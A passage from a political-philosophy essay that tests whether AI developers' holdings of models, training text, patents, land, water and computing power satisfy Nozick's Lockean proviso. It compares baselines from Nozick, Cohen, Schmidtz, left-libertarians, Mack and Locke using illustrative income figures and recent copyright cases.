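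The sick may need the drug as badly as the travellers need water, and the researcher's monopoly may be just as complete. Nozick takes this to show that the proviso is not an end-state principle, since it concerns how one person's appropriation affects others, not how well off they end up. The verdict on the researcher depends on the chemicals remaining plentiful. If the researcher had used up a scarce ingredient that other people needed, they might have a complaint. An AI developer's title could likewise depend on what it had used.

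A person who discovers a natural substance falls somewhere in between. Suppose someone finds it in a remote place, learns that it treats a disease and takes the whole supply. At first nobody is worse off, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have. Nozick suggests that this might justify limiting the finder's title, for example by restricting the right to leave it to an heir.

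He applies similar reasoning to patents. A patent takes nothing from the public if the invention would not otherwise exist, but it does deprive anyone who later invents the same thing independently. Nozick thinks independent inventors should be free to use and sell their invention, though they may have to prove that they did not copy it. Proving this would often be hard, and once an invention is known, few people try to invent it again. He therefore suggests limiting patents to roughly the time someone else would have taken to make the discovery.

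Suppose others would have invented a device eight years later. An eight-year patent would leave them about where they would have been, while a twenty-year patent would deprive them of the device for twelve years. If several rivals were only months away from the same invention, a patent lasting more than a few months would be hard to justify on these grounds.

### Why Nozick expected free markets to comply

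Nozick predicts that free markets will not breach the proviso in practice, mainly because the baseline is very low compared with what a society with private property can produce. A person could fall below it only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island. This may be why his examples of a breach, as *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso* observes, all concern life and death. None involves someone who badly wants an emerald when another person owns them all.

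He also suggests a rough way to measure how much original appropriation matters, by the share of income that comes from unimproved land and raw materials. He cites the libertarian writer David Friedman, who suggested that this share was at most 5 per cent of national income in the United States. If so, most income comes from what people do with resources, and latecomers have lost relatively little by not owning the resources. But Nozick notes that Friedman did not estimate how much of today's wealth came from such income in the past.

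Another reason is that Nozick does not expect ordinary businesses, which only compete with each other, to become monopolies in the way private protection agencies would. Earlier in the book, he argues that one agency would come to dominate an area because agencies use force when their clients' claims conflict.

His prediction assumes that the benefits of private property reach everyone. *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso* tests this with Kiribati, a Pacific island state that could be under water within this century because of industrialisation elsewhere. It argues that private property made this industrialisation possible. If others left the islanders to drown, the islanders would have been better off in a world without property, and everyone whose holdings contributed to the flooding would be in breach of the proviso. Avoiding this might take little, since the owners would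 probably only have to help the islanders move to a country such as Australia, where they could enjoy the usual benefits of private property. A defender of Nozick could answer that pollution already violates people's rights, so climate change isn't a case of a market operating freely.

Nozick accepts that his prediction is an empirical claim about history, and says that people who reject it are making one too. He infers from the prediction that the proviso will give the state little to do. But if a market did push people below the baseline, they would be entitled to compensation as a matter of justice, and his minimal state would enforce that claim.

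## Do AI developers appropriate anything that others could once use?

Even if AI pushed people below the baseline, the proviso would give them a claim on a developer only if the developer, or someone it bought from, had taken something out of common use. Whether this has happened depends on the kind of thing the developer uses or holds. Nozick never wrote about AI developers, so the classification below is a reconstruction.

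| What developers use or hold | Could others use it freely before? | Can they still? | Claim on an entitlement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | No, the models did not exist | No | Usually none |
| Text that nobody owns | Yes | Yes | None |
| Text that other people own | Only within limits | Only within limits | Rectification, if the use was unjust |
| Patented methods | No, but they might soon have found them | Only with a licence | A shorter patent, or compensation |
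| Land, water and minerals | Sometimes | Often not | Compensation under the proviso |
| Customers and jobs | No, these depend on other people's choices | No | None for competition alone |

### Trained models

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Nobody could use ChatGPT's weights before OpenAI produced them, so OpenAI did not take them from anyone. In this respect a model resembles the drug in Nozick's example, and the developer may set the terms of sale as long as other people can still get the ingredients.

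In *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited* (2012), the philosopher Adam Moore reaches a similar conclusion about ideas in general. He treats the proviso as a "no harm, no foul" rule. If I invent a recipe for spicy noodles and keep it to myself, you are no worse off than you were before I invented it. Moore says the same about an inventor who discovers how to cure cancer and then keeps the technique secret or charges an excessive price. The inventor could save sick people, but Moore thinks that failing to make people better off is different from making them worse off. On this view, a company that kept its most capable model for its own use would not breach the proviso, however much good the model could do elsewhere.

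An argument from the economist Israel Kirzner would free AI developers from the proviso. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, Kirzner's *Entrepreneurship, Entitlement, and Economic Justice* (1978) holds that people who discover a resource are really creating it, and that creators are entitled to their creations. The Mercatus Center's summary of his book *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* calls this the "finders-keepers" rule. If Kirzner is right, the proviso has nothing to restrict, because nobody else could have used a thing that did not exist until someone discovered it.

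Econlib's *The Entrepreneurial Justice of the Market Process* explains that Kirzner distinguishes turning given inputs into a product from discovery, which creates the value of both the inputs and the product. Web text might be an example of such a discovered input. It existed for years before anyone saw how much it was worth as training material, so a follower of Kirzner could say that developers created its value by noticing it.

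Kirzner's argument proves too much, because it would also count a traveller as the creator of the only water hole if he reached it first and saw what he could charge for it. Yet other travellers were on their way and would soon have found it, and Nozick does not let him claim it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Kirzner's argument fails but does not explain why, and this case suggests a reason.

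The argument also fits today's AI industry rather badly. According to a review of Kirzner's book from FEE, an American free-market foundation, his entrepreneur does not deliberately spend any resources on discovery, but notices what everyone else has overlooked. Early bets on large language models may have fit this description, but developers now spend billions of dollars on planned training runs, and several are pursuing the same opportunity.

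Moore's approach puts the burden of proof on critics of property. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, describes this as a shift from asking "why intellectual property?" to asking "why not?". He disputes the claim that copyright always satisfies the proviso. One reason for doubt is that people can come to depend on a new thing, so that losing access leaves them worse off than if it had never existed.

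The legal scholar Wendy Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, illustrates this with an inventor who makes a health-giving enzyme from common ingredients. The enzyme goes into the drinking water, and some people who drink it can no longer get nourishment from carbohydrates without it. If the inventor may then stop others from making the enzyme, these people could starve among plentiful food. The common is then no longer "as good" for them, even though it holds as much as before.

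Moore replies that the inventor wrongs people by giving them the enzyme without their consent. He doubts that the inventor would do wrong by withdrawing it from someone who had knowingly agreed to take it with all its risks. Similarly, an accounting firm that dismisses its bookkeepers and rebuilds its work around one company's model may be unable to go back, but it accepted that risk, although its clients did not. Rival models weaken Gordon's argument, though, because people who depend on AI can often switch supplier, whereas her inventor controls the only source.

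### Text that nobody owns

Some of the text that developers use is in the public domain, including the works of Charles Darwin and the opinions of American judges. Any number of people can use a text at once, which is not true of a field. After a company trains a model on *On the Origin of Species*, everyone else can still read it, print it or train a model of their own on it. Nobody has lost the use of anything, so the proviso does not apply.

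Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI to the enclosure movement, in which English landowners turned common land into private property between about 1600 and 1800. The paper treats the scientific literature and human culture as commons too, and accepts that "in a limited view" AI leaves them untouched because developers build something new. But Williams argues that developers still turn common wealth into private gain on an enormous scale, and considers this theft. The argument relies partly on research suggesting that training text would be the most expensive part of a major model if developers had to pay people to write it.

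On an entitlement view, people do not owe others a share of their gains just because the gains are large. Gordon reads Locke as letting people keep whatever they make from the common, without accounting to anyone for the profit, provided they do not reduce other people's ability to use it. Williams adopts a definition of commons as things that "no one owns", and if no one owns them, it is hard to see who could charge rent for their use. One could say instead that humanity owns its culture jointly, but Nozick points out that believers in collective property must also explain how their property rights arise.

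Even if writers supplied most of a model's value, that adds little to the entitlement case for sharing the gains. Nozick considers the idea that people should own only the value their labour adds to a thing, and says nobody has devised a coherent property system on that basis.

Williams also complains that people damage shared projects by using AI to flood them with poor work faster than volunteers can check it. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, and one count found more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. This is a real loss to people who use the commons, but users of AI, rather than its developers, do most of the damage, and they do not appropriate the commons by doing so.

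Gordon's version of the proviso is broader. She thinks that if a new creation makes the public domain less valuable, people may use the creation as much as they need to restore their position. On this reasoning, researchers might have a claim to use the models, perhaps to filter out bad papers, but they would have no claim to a share of the profits.

Some websites, including Reddit, have restricted automated copying, so academic researchers and new companies may be unable to collect text that earlier developers took freely. Developers may have prompted these restrictions, but they did not appropriate the text, because the websites are controlling access to their own services.

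### Text that other people own

Much of the text that developers use belongs to someone. The proviso governs how unowned things become property, so it is the wrong test for this text. The relevant questions are whether the developer needed the owner's permission, whether it had that permission, and what rectification requires if it did wrong.

An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, uses Locke's theory to argue that if people come to own things by working on them, writers and artists already owned the works that developers collected without consent or payment. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) finds the same reasoning behind many complaints about AI training. A Lockean approach to copyright treats a creator's work like land, so any use without payment is free-riding.

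When a developer copies a book, the writer still has it, but Moore argues that the writer has lost control of what they made. Copying someone's financial records also leaves them with the records, but that doesn't give anyone a right to copy them. Gordon compares a commercial copyist to a stranger who takes apples that someone else has picked, only to save himself the work, when the trees are still full of equally good fruit.

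But Gordon also insists that basic ideas, such as the plot in which children of warring families fall in love, must stay free for later writers. Someone who reads a thousand love stories and then writes one has taken nothing that belongs to the authors. It is debatable whether training a model is more like reading those stories or taking those apples. American courts are considering a legal version of this question under fair use doctrine, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

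The first American appeals court to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use sided with the copyright owner, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit decided a case between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, reports that ROSS first asked for a licence to train on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then bought memos that another company had distilled from Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise the main legal points in each opinion. The Third Circuit held that the headnotes were copyrightable and that ROSS's use was not fair.

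If Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes, the case is simple on an entitlement view, because the owner had refused to sell and the company that supplied the memos could not pass on rights it did not have. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues, however, that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Gordon's proviso also counts against ownership if a headnote restates a judge's point in almost the only words available, because the owner has then taken part of a public document out of common use.

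The ruling does not settle the matter for chatbots, since ROSS's tool did not generate new content. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use, though one said that such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, as Authors Alliance noted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

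The judge in one of the California cases accepted that Anthropic could train on books, but not that it could build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covers roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 a book before legal fees.

Whether this is enough depends on what the injustice was, because rectification is meant to restore the holdings people would have had without it. If Anthropic's only wrong was using pirated copies, it could have avoided it by buying a copy of each book. Most authors would then have earned a few dollars, so $3,000 is far more than they lost. If the training itself needed permission, Anthropic would have had to negotiate a licence or leave the book out. Unlike a herder who merely used a common field, the authors owned their books, so they could have held out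 for a share of the gains, and nobody knows what price they would have reached.

Williams calls the money going back to the people who built the commons a pittance compared with the trillions of dollars AI companies hope to earn. On an entitlement view, that comparison matters only if authors could have bargained for a share of those earnings.

Some programmers release their software under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone change it but requires derivative works to carry the same licence. This resembles Vallentyne's example of the king, because people who receive the code get only the rights the programmers chose to pass on. If a model trained on such code counts as a derivative work, which is far from clear, its developer may have to share the model on the same terms.

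Even if using someone's book to train a model were unjust, the author would not necessarily own part of the model. *Locke, Meet Claude* (Frazier, 2026) argues that people who tailor AI tools to their own values and goals mix their labour with them, so the tools increasingly count as their property. Frazier wants to protect users against government interference, but the same reasoning might give writers a stake in the models their work helped to shape. Both the users' and the writers' claims face Nozick's question about whether someone who pours tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea. A writer whose book is a tiny part of the trillions of words used in training may likewise gain no stake in the model.

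Tracing every writer whose work a developer used would be impractical, so any rectification would have to be rough. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would control access to important training data, with a fund paid for by a royalty on the revenue of AI models. The paper proposes the fund as a way to address the harms of AI, but it could also serve as rough rectification. The royalty would start long before a company made a windfall, which suits a debt for something already taken. But a general fund might pay people whose work nobody used and miss some whose work developers took.

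### Exclusive rights over methods

A company that keeps a training method secret leaves its rivals free to discover it themselves, but a patent also binds people who would have found the method without help. Google, for example, holds a US patent on a version of the transformer, the neural-network design that its researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models now use. It does not seem to have enforced the patent against rival developers.

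American patents normally last twenty years from the date of application. Nozick would limit a patent to the time others would have taken to make the same invention independently. Several groups were working on related designs in 2017, so for the transformer that limit would probably have been a few years at most.

Gordon's argument about dependence applies here too. She imagines a mathematician who may use only Roman numerals after her culture has adopted Arabic ones. Although the Roman numerals are all still available to her, she can no longer contribute much to mathematics. An AI researcher who had to avoid transformers would be in a similar position.

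Gordon might still allow the inventor a reward. Suppose someone invented the symphony, and this made every musician $100 richer. She thinks the inventor could charge for the form, as long as using it cost a musician no more than $100 in total, including the trouble of arranging payment. Nobody would be worse off than if the symphony had never existed. A court or legislature would have to cap the price, since an ordinary owner could charge more or refuse to sell.

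If several companies have AI models that could find the same algorithm within weeks, Nozick's limit allows only a very short patent. A company years ahead of the rest could still have a long one.

### Land, water, minerals and computing power

The proviso applies most directly to the physical resources data centres need. Land, rivers, groundwater and minerals existed before anyone claimed them, and one person's use often leaves less for others. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Generating electricity can use up water, fuel and land that others might have used, although electricity is not itself a common resource, because people have to produce it.

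Developers generally buy or rent what they need from existing owners. They are still bound by the proviso, because its limits on the original appropriation pass to each new owner. But higher prices alone do not breach it. If a data centre outbids a farmer for a field, the farmer loses a chance to buy the field, not free use of it.

Shared groundwater is a better case. Suppose a data centre's deep well forces 200 households that drew water from the same source to spend $500 a year each to replace it. The company owes them $100,000 a year, or less if they could reasonably reduce the loss. It owes this to those households, not to humanity in general, whether or not it makes a profit.

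Computing power can look like a natural resource when it is scarce. Frazier suggests that one firm's growing control of computing power may become a Lockean concern, because Locke thought nobody should take more than they could use before it spoiled. Frazier admits that the firm would probably use all its computers, so suggests asking whether researchers and others still have enough for basic work. Nozick wonders whether a separate rule against waste has any purpose once the proviso is satisfied.

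Chips are closer to the drug than to the water hole, since they exist only because manufacturers made them. A developer could therefore presumably buy a chipmaker's whole output without violating the proviso. But if making the chips exhausted a mineral that other people had been free to use, the proviso would limit what the chipmaker and its customers could do with the chips.

These debts would probably be small compared with a windfall, because an AI company earns most of its money from engineering and software, not from unimproved land and raw materials.

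### Customers and jobs

An illustrator who loses clients to an image generator may lose their whole income, but they only had a right to offer their work, not to have anyone buy it. This is why Nozick doesn't count losses from competition under the proviso. The same holds for an employee whose employer replaces them with software, unless the employer breaks a contract.

Gordon similarly reads Locke as saying that only losses in people's ability to use the common can defeat a claim to property. She notes that courts have sometimes protected interests that nobody owns, such as a barber's relationship with his customers. But those cases involved malicious harm, whereas AI developers mostly compete for profit.

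Competition is a harder problem for Moore than for Nozick because Moore's theory can count a lost opportunity as a loss. He imagines that Fred and Ginger write nearly identical programs at the same time. Fred has a distribution contract that lets him swamp the market, so Ginger can't sell hers. Fred's control of his program seems to make her worse off, which would mean that he had no right to it. Moore answers that Ginger's chance of profit depended on the same property system that let Fred beat her, and always carried the risk that a competitor would do so. He adds that the system as a whole could make up her loss. The problem does not arise for Nozick, because Ginger can still use everything she could use before.

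The case is different when a competitor uses your property unjustly. Suppose a developer trains a translation model on a translator's copyrighted work without permission, and the translator's clients then switch to the model. If the training was unjust, rectification depends on what would have happened without it. The translator might have kept those clients, in which case the lost income would be part of what the developer owes. Similarly, ROSS used Westlaw's headnotes to build a tool that competed with Westlaw.

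This argument is a reconstruction, but it gives some displaced workers a stronger claim than the proviso does. It depends on whether training without permission is unjust and whether developers could have built an equally good model from licensed and public-domain text. If they could have, the translator would have lost the clients anyway, and the developer would owe only for the use of the text. The claim covers only people whose work developers used, so a warehouse worker replaced by a robot would usually have to rely on the proviso. That worker would have a better case if wages collapsed when other people already owned all the useful land.

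## Worse off than what, and is there a minimum no one may fall below?

Whether that worker has a claim depends on what we compare the new wage with. Suppose someone without property earned $60,000 a year before AI and earns $30,000 after it. If nobody had ever owned land, they could have made a living from it worth $10,000 a year. They need $8,000 a year to survive and $40,000 to live decently. Their neighbour is too ill to work, has no income and would not have survived on open land. Suppose also that the world's natural resources bring in $5,000 a year for each person alive. These figures are illustrative.

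| Standard of comparison | Level it sets | Debt to the worker | Debt to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common use of unowned land (Nozick) | 10 for the worker, 0 for the neighbour | 0 | 0 |
| Position just before AI | 60 for the worker, 0 for the neighbour | 30 | 0 |
| Joint ownership of the earth | Whatever each could bargain for | Unclear | Unclear |
| Equal shares of natural resources | 5 on top of other income | 5 | 5 |
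| No proviso at all | None | 0 | 0 |
| Survival (Locke's duty of charity) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Enough for a decent life | 40 | 10 | 40 |

Spafford (2023), in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, takes up the philosopher Daniel Attas's list of what the proviso leaves open. Besides the baseline, one must specify in what respect people may not be worse off, what may not make them worse off, which people count, and how long the protection lasts. Attas argues that appropriators can satisfy the proviso only if one fills these gaps leniently, and that libertarians have no good grounds for filling them that way.

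### What open land would have provided

Nozick never states his baseline outright. He asks, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" (quoted on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian), and leaves the question for later work. Yet four pages later he says the baseline is very low. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, wonders how Nozick can be so sure after declining to specify it. Readers usually take the baseline to be a world in which everything stayed in common use.

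On that baseline, nobody owes the worker anything, although their income has halved from 60 to 30. The freedom to use things that nobody owns was worth 10 to them, and they get 30 in a society with private property. They never had a right to 60, which they earned only because employers wanted their work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible baseline: how well off a person would be if all natural things, or even all owned things, now returned to the common. Including all owned things would matter a great deal for AI, because the common would then contain factories, data centres and trained models. If the worker could get 50 by using them, the debt would be 20. But these things were never open to everyone, so their owners did not end anybody's freedom to use them, and Nozick's reasoning gives no grounds for counting them.

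The philosopher David Schmidtz thinks critics of property overrate the commons. In *The Institution of Property*, he answers the complaint that an appropriation does not leave enough and as good for others by asking "compared to what?" He describes coral reefs where people began fishing with bleach. The bleach suffocates the fish, which float to the surface, but it also kills the coral. A fisherman who refuses to use bleach does not save the reef for his children, because the next person will destroy it anyway. To save it, the fishermen need a right to keep others out.

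The worker's 10 might therefore not have lasted. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the proviso requires people to appropriate it. *The “Self-Defeating Morality” of the Lockean Proviso* (Makovi 2015) quotes Schmidtz's earlier remark that leaving goods in common "practically ensures their ruin". Schmidtz also denies that the first people to arrive fare best. The colonists who settled Jamestown in 1607 took land for free, but the poorest people today can expect to live several decades longer than they did.

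This strengthens the case against the worker, but it does not show that private ownership is the only alternative to ruin. Christmas (2019) notes in *Ambidextrous Lockeanism* that the tragedy of the commons is far from inevitable. Schmidtz agrees that the fishermen could exclude outsiders as a group and that private property is not always the best remedy. He also accepts that some hunter-gatherers, who attach no value to longer lives or modern goods, may lose more than they gain. He answers that they would have to claim territory themselves, because oil companies would gladly treat it as an open commons.

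Other critics think the baseline is higher than Nozick supposed. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall argue that the poorest people, even in rich countries, live worse than they could expect to in a band of hunter-gatherers that shared its land. If open land would have given the worker a life worth 35, the debt would be 5. So even Nozick's test depends on a disputed question about how people lived before property.

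### The position just before AI

People who say that AI has made them worse off usually mean worse off than before. If the comparison is with the worker's old income of 60, the debt would be 30. Nozick supports a similar comparison when he says that taking a thing gives no permanent title if it "thereby" worsens the position of people who may no longer use it. This suggests comparing today's economy with the same economy if that one thing had stayed open to everyone. But Nozick also asks whether a whole system of property makes people worse off, and Spafford points out that Nozick spends much more space on the benefits of the system.

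The choice between these tests could decide whether a company owes compensation. Suppose a worker made 60 by fishing in a lake that anyone could use, until an AI company took the water to cool a data centre. The company owes the worker 30 if we test this particular appropriation, but nothing if we test the whole system, because the worker still has more than 10.

Attas argues that the test should apply to the particular appropriation, since the benefits of property in general do not explain why this company should have this lake. A defender of testing the property system as a whole might reply that whatever justifies a whole also justifies its parts, as a life-saving operation justifies opening the patient's chest. Spafford answers that the operation would not justify leaving a toy car in the chest, because the car does nothing to save the patient. Likewise, the benefits of property could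 justify taking the lake only if taking it contributed to those benefits.

Schmidtz has a better defence. He compares appropriation to a move in a game. A single move may look arbitrary, but people benefit from clear rules about who owns what, and they would lose some of those benefits if a rule reopened every claim. This is a good reason to let the company keep its title, but a weaker reason for refusing to pay the fisherman, since a rule that required payment could be just as clear.

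Neither test helps if the worker's income fell because customers preferred an AI service, since Nozick does not count losses from competition. A general right to one's previous income would have given candlemakers a claim against the makers of electric lights, and paid the most to those who had earned the most. AI might be different because displaced workers would have nowhere else to go, but that complaint is about their lack of options, which could be just as bad for someone who had never earned 60.

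Even the fisherman's claim might be smaller than 30. If the fish had been dying out and he would have earned only 45 this year anyway, the company would owe him 15. The proviso compares his position with what it would have been, which need not be what it was last year.

### Other ways to share the same land

Cohen objects that Nozick considers too few alternatives. Cohen imagines two people, A and B, who live off the same open land. Suppose each gets 10 bushels of wheat from it (Cohen uses letters, not numbers). A takes all the land, organises the work better, pays B 12 bushels and keeps 18. B has more than before, so A has met Nozick's condition.

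But B might have been just as good an organiser. If B had taken the land first, B would have had 18 bushels and A 12. Cohen asks why B should accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if B had held back out of consideration for A. If B is the better organiser, both might have done better under B, with 20 for A and 22 for B. A's claim would still meet the condition, even though it leaves both with less than they could have had.

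A could even claim the land, pay B 12 bushels to plan and do the work, and keep the rest. Nozick's condition therefore does not ensure that the gains go to the people who produce them. Cohen also sets aside the fact that B now has to take orders from A, which B might mind.

Similarly, the worker who earns 30 might have earned 50 if a public body had built the AI, or if employees had owned shares in the companies that did. Nozick's test leaves out these possibilities because it compares the present only with open land.

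One of Cohen's alternatives is joint ownership. Anyone may use unowned land, but if everybody owns the land together, nobody may take part of it without the others' agreement. Similarly, when two people own a house together, one can't wall off a third of it against the other's will, even if the rest is worth more than the other's share. B could therefore refuse to let A take the land until A offered better terms, perhaps 15 bushels instead of 12. The worker could also bargain over the land and minerals that AI companies use, though the example doesn't show what the worker would get.

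Cohen admits that joint ownership has an obvious drawback. People can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so if they needed everyone's permission to use it, owning themselves would be worth very little. He adds that workers without property are in a similar position, because they need an owner's permission to use anything. An owner might answer that workers can usually try another employer, whereas joint owners would have to satisfy everybody.

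Cohen also concedes that no system could satisfy a proviso covering every alternative, because somebody would always do better under some other arrangement. The tallest person, for example, would do better in a society where everyone else was that person's slave. Cohen concludes that we should stop judging whole economic systems this way and suggests looking to Rawls's principle about the worst-off group instead. So his argument undermines Nozick's confidence that owners owe nothing, but it doesn't establish what they owe. Schmidtz's point about ruined reefs doesn't answer Cohen's argument, because joint owners could also keep out people with bleach.

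### An equal share of natural resources

Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves but that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. This view is appealing because a person's arm seems to belong to them in a way that an untouched lake does not belong to whoever gets there first. Working on something does not always make it yours, either. *On Mack on Locke on Property* gives the example of a trespasser who secretly plants crops on your land, and who owns their labour but does not gain your field by it.

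Left-libertarians, who include Hillel Steiner, Michael Otsuka and Vallentyne, disagree about what makes shares equal. According to Spafford, Steiner measures them by market value, while Otsuka requires that they give their owners an equal opportunity for well-being. People who hold more than their share would owe something to people who hold less.

The figure of 5 in the example comes from David Friedman's estimate that at most 5 per cent of income comes from unimproved resources. If the average income is 100, an equal share is at most 5. By Steiner's measure, the worker should get that share whether they earn 30, 60 or 300, because the claim does not depend on AI having lowered their wage. The duty to pay does not fall mainly on AI developers either. A software company with a few offices might owe less than a family with a large estate, while a company that held many mines and data-centre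 sites could owe more.

An equal share does not guarantee a minimum level of welfare. It would raise the worker's income to 35, still 5 short of a decent living, and leave the neighbour with less than they need to survive. Otsuka's measure would do more for both, because someone whose abilities earn little needs more resources to have the same opportunities. The worker's share might therefore grow as their skills lost value, while people with better prospects would get less.

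Kogelmann (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, raises a practical objection to left-libertarian provisos. Using a formal model, he found that, under plausible assumptions, a right-libertarian proviso would serve the aims behind left-libertarianism better than a left-libertarian one. If he is right, left-libertarians may have to choose between equal shares and the aims that led them to favor equal shares.

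Spafford, on the other hand, argues that a recent right-libertarian proviso, proposed by Bas van der Vossen, leads to equal shares. It says that an appropriation must not leave people "subjected", meaning that their chance to acquire property depends on someone else's choice. Van der Vossen thinks workers can avoid this even after others have taken all the land, as long as many employers compete to hire them. The worker who earns 30 would then have no complaint, but a worker nobody wanted to hire would.

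Spafford's counterexample has two owners, X and Y, who hold everything, and a latecomer, Z. If only Y will hire Z, then Z depends on Y. If both will, Z depends on neither, but Y could take land without subjecting Z only because X was also willing to hire Z, so Y's own chance to acquire property depended on X. Spafford argues that the same kind of dependence arises again with a third owner, and with any number of owners. He concludes that some resources must remain for latecomers, and he sees no reason to leave them less than an equal share.

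Van der Vossen could reply that only substantial dependence on others counts, and that X's decision hardly matters when there are a million other employers. Spafford mentions this reply and objects that how much the decision matters depends on how one describes the right. If someone else eats an acorn, that hardly limits your right to eat acorns, but it ends your right to eat that one. Still, most people would probably find it odd to say that a worker with a million possible employers was at anyone's mercy.

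### Doing without a proviso

Spafford lists the economist Murray Rothbard and the philosophers Jan Narveson and Edward Feser among the right-libertarians who think that first owners owe nobody anything. Rothbard worried that Locke's proviso could rule out all private ownership of land, since any taking leaves less for everyone else. Feser argues that if nobody owns a thing, nobody has a right to it, so taking it can't wrong anyone. On this view, the worker would have no claim whether they ended up with 30, 10 or nothing.

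Kinsella (2009), in *Down with the Lockean Proviso*, takes the same side but does not defend every existing property title. He thinks governments never legitimately own land and objects that they stop other people from claiming it. An AI company that got its land from a government might therefore have a weak claim to it even on a theory with no proviso.

The reply to Feser is that people do lose something when others take an unowned thing. Before anyone claims a piece of land, everyone is free to walk across it or plant a garden on it, and Schmidtz says that whoever claims it cancels those liberties. Bruenig (2015), a critic of libertarianism, says more harshly in *Why Have Property At All?* that the owner threatens violence against people who have done nothing to provoke it. Without a proviso, the traveller who reached the only water hole first could rightfully let the others die of thirst.

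Feser does not quite accept that result. According to *The self-ownership proviso: A critique* (2018), he thinks owners may not use their property in a way that severely restricts others' ability to interact with the world. So he limits what the owner may do with the water hole, but not its acquisition.

### Why Nozick's proviso is not a welfare floor

Nozick's proviso does not guarantee everyone a basic standard of living, though readers often take it to. Bruenig describes a "Nozickian-like" proviso on which owners who fence people off from resources must give them enough to live on. On Nozick's own version, letting the ill neighbour die does not put them below their baseline, because they would have died on open land. Cohen similarly writes that, on Nozick's view, people whose labour nobody will buy may die, but they would have died in the state of nature anyway.

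The proviso can also require payments to people who live well above any minimum. Suppose a skilled hunter would have had a life worth 50 on open land but now has one worth 45. The hunter can live decently on this, but the owners still owe the hunter 5. A welfare floor would give the hunter nothing and the neighbour 40.

Even when owners have breached the proviso, the compensation they owe need not raise anyone to a decent living. If the worker's wage fell from 30 to 4, the owners would owe 6. The worker would then have 10 and still be 30 short of what they need.

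The mistake is understandable, because most of Nozick's examples concern people who will die without help, and he says the results of his theory may coincide with those of a rule about catastrophes. His footnote about Charles Fourier adds to the confusion. Nozick agrees with Fourier that losing the freedoms of life before civilisation can be a reason for compensation, but he also counts what people received in exchange. He limits compensation to those for whom civilisation was a net loss, and adds "if any", which suggests he was not sure such people existed.

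Fourier would give the minimum to the worker, the neighbour and a millionaire. Nozick would give nothing to the worker, whose living, worth 30, outweighs lost freedoms worth 10. Nor would he give anything to the neighbour, who was too ill to hunt or gather and so gained little from being free to do so. He would recognise a claim only from someone like the hunter.

Natural Rights Libertarian reads the footnote more generously. On its account, owners may take things out of common use only if they commit to a social safety net, because they have pushed everyone else into the property system without their consent. A libertarian could reasonably take this position, but it is closer to Fourier's than to Nozick's, since Nozick does not require the consent of latecomers.

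### Views that set a minimum

Locke himself provided something more like a floor elsewhere in *Two Treatises of Government*. In the first treatise he says that charity gives a needy person a title to "so much out of another's plenty, as will keep him from extreme want", if they have no other means to survive. Scholars disagree about whether he thought the state should enforce this. But "title" suggests a right, and he adds that a rich man may not use someone's need to make them his servant.

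Locke's duty of charity would give the ill neighbour 8, which Nozick's proviso would not, but it would give nothing to the worker, who can survive on 30. If the worker's wage fell to 4, the duty of charity would require giving them 4 more and the proviso 6 more, so neither rule is always more generous. The rules also differ in who has to pay. The duty of charity falls on anyone with plenty, including an AI developer that has never taken anything out of common use.

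Eric Mack's proviso falls between Nozick's and a welfare floor. Mack (1995), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, starts from the claim that people have strong rights over their bodies, talents and energies. These rights would mean little if others could make them impossible to use, so owners must not severely disable other people's ability to act on the world. According to Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, Mack applies this requirement to acquiring things, to using them and to whole systems of property.

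The worker who earns 30 can still use their abilities, so Mack's proviso would probably not help them. They would have a strong complaint if owners held all the land and nobody would pay for human work, because they would then have nothing to use their abilities on. The neighbour would have no such complaint, because illness, not the owners, stops them from working. Mack protects people's opportunity to support themselves but does not promise that they will succeed.

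Mack warns against using the natural world to set the baseline, which could make his proviso more protective than Nozick's. If open land had been barren, an unemployed worker might be no worse off than in a world without property, but owners could still be disabling them by keeping them away from everything useful. Rodgers doubts that Mack can avoid the comparison entirely, since knowing whether owners have disabled someone seems to require knowing what that person could have done in an unowned world. *The self-ownership proviso: A critique* makes the deeper objection that owning yourself does not give you a claim to limit what others do with their property.

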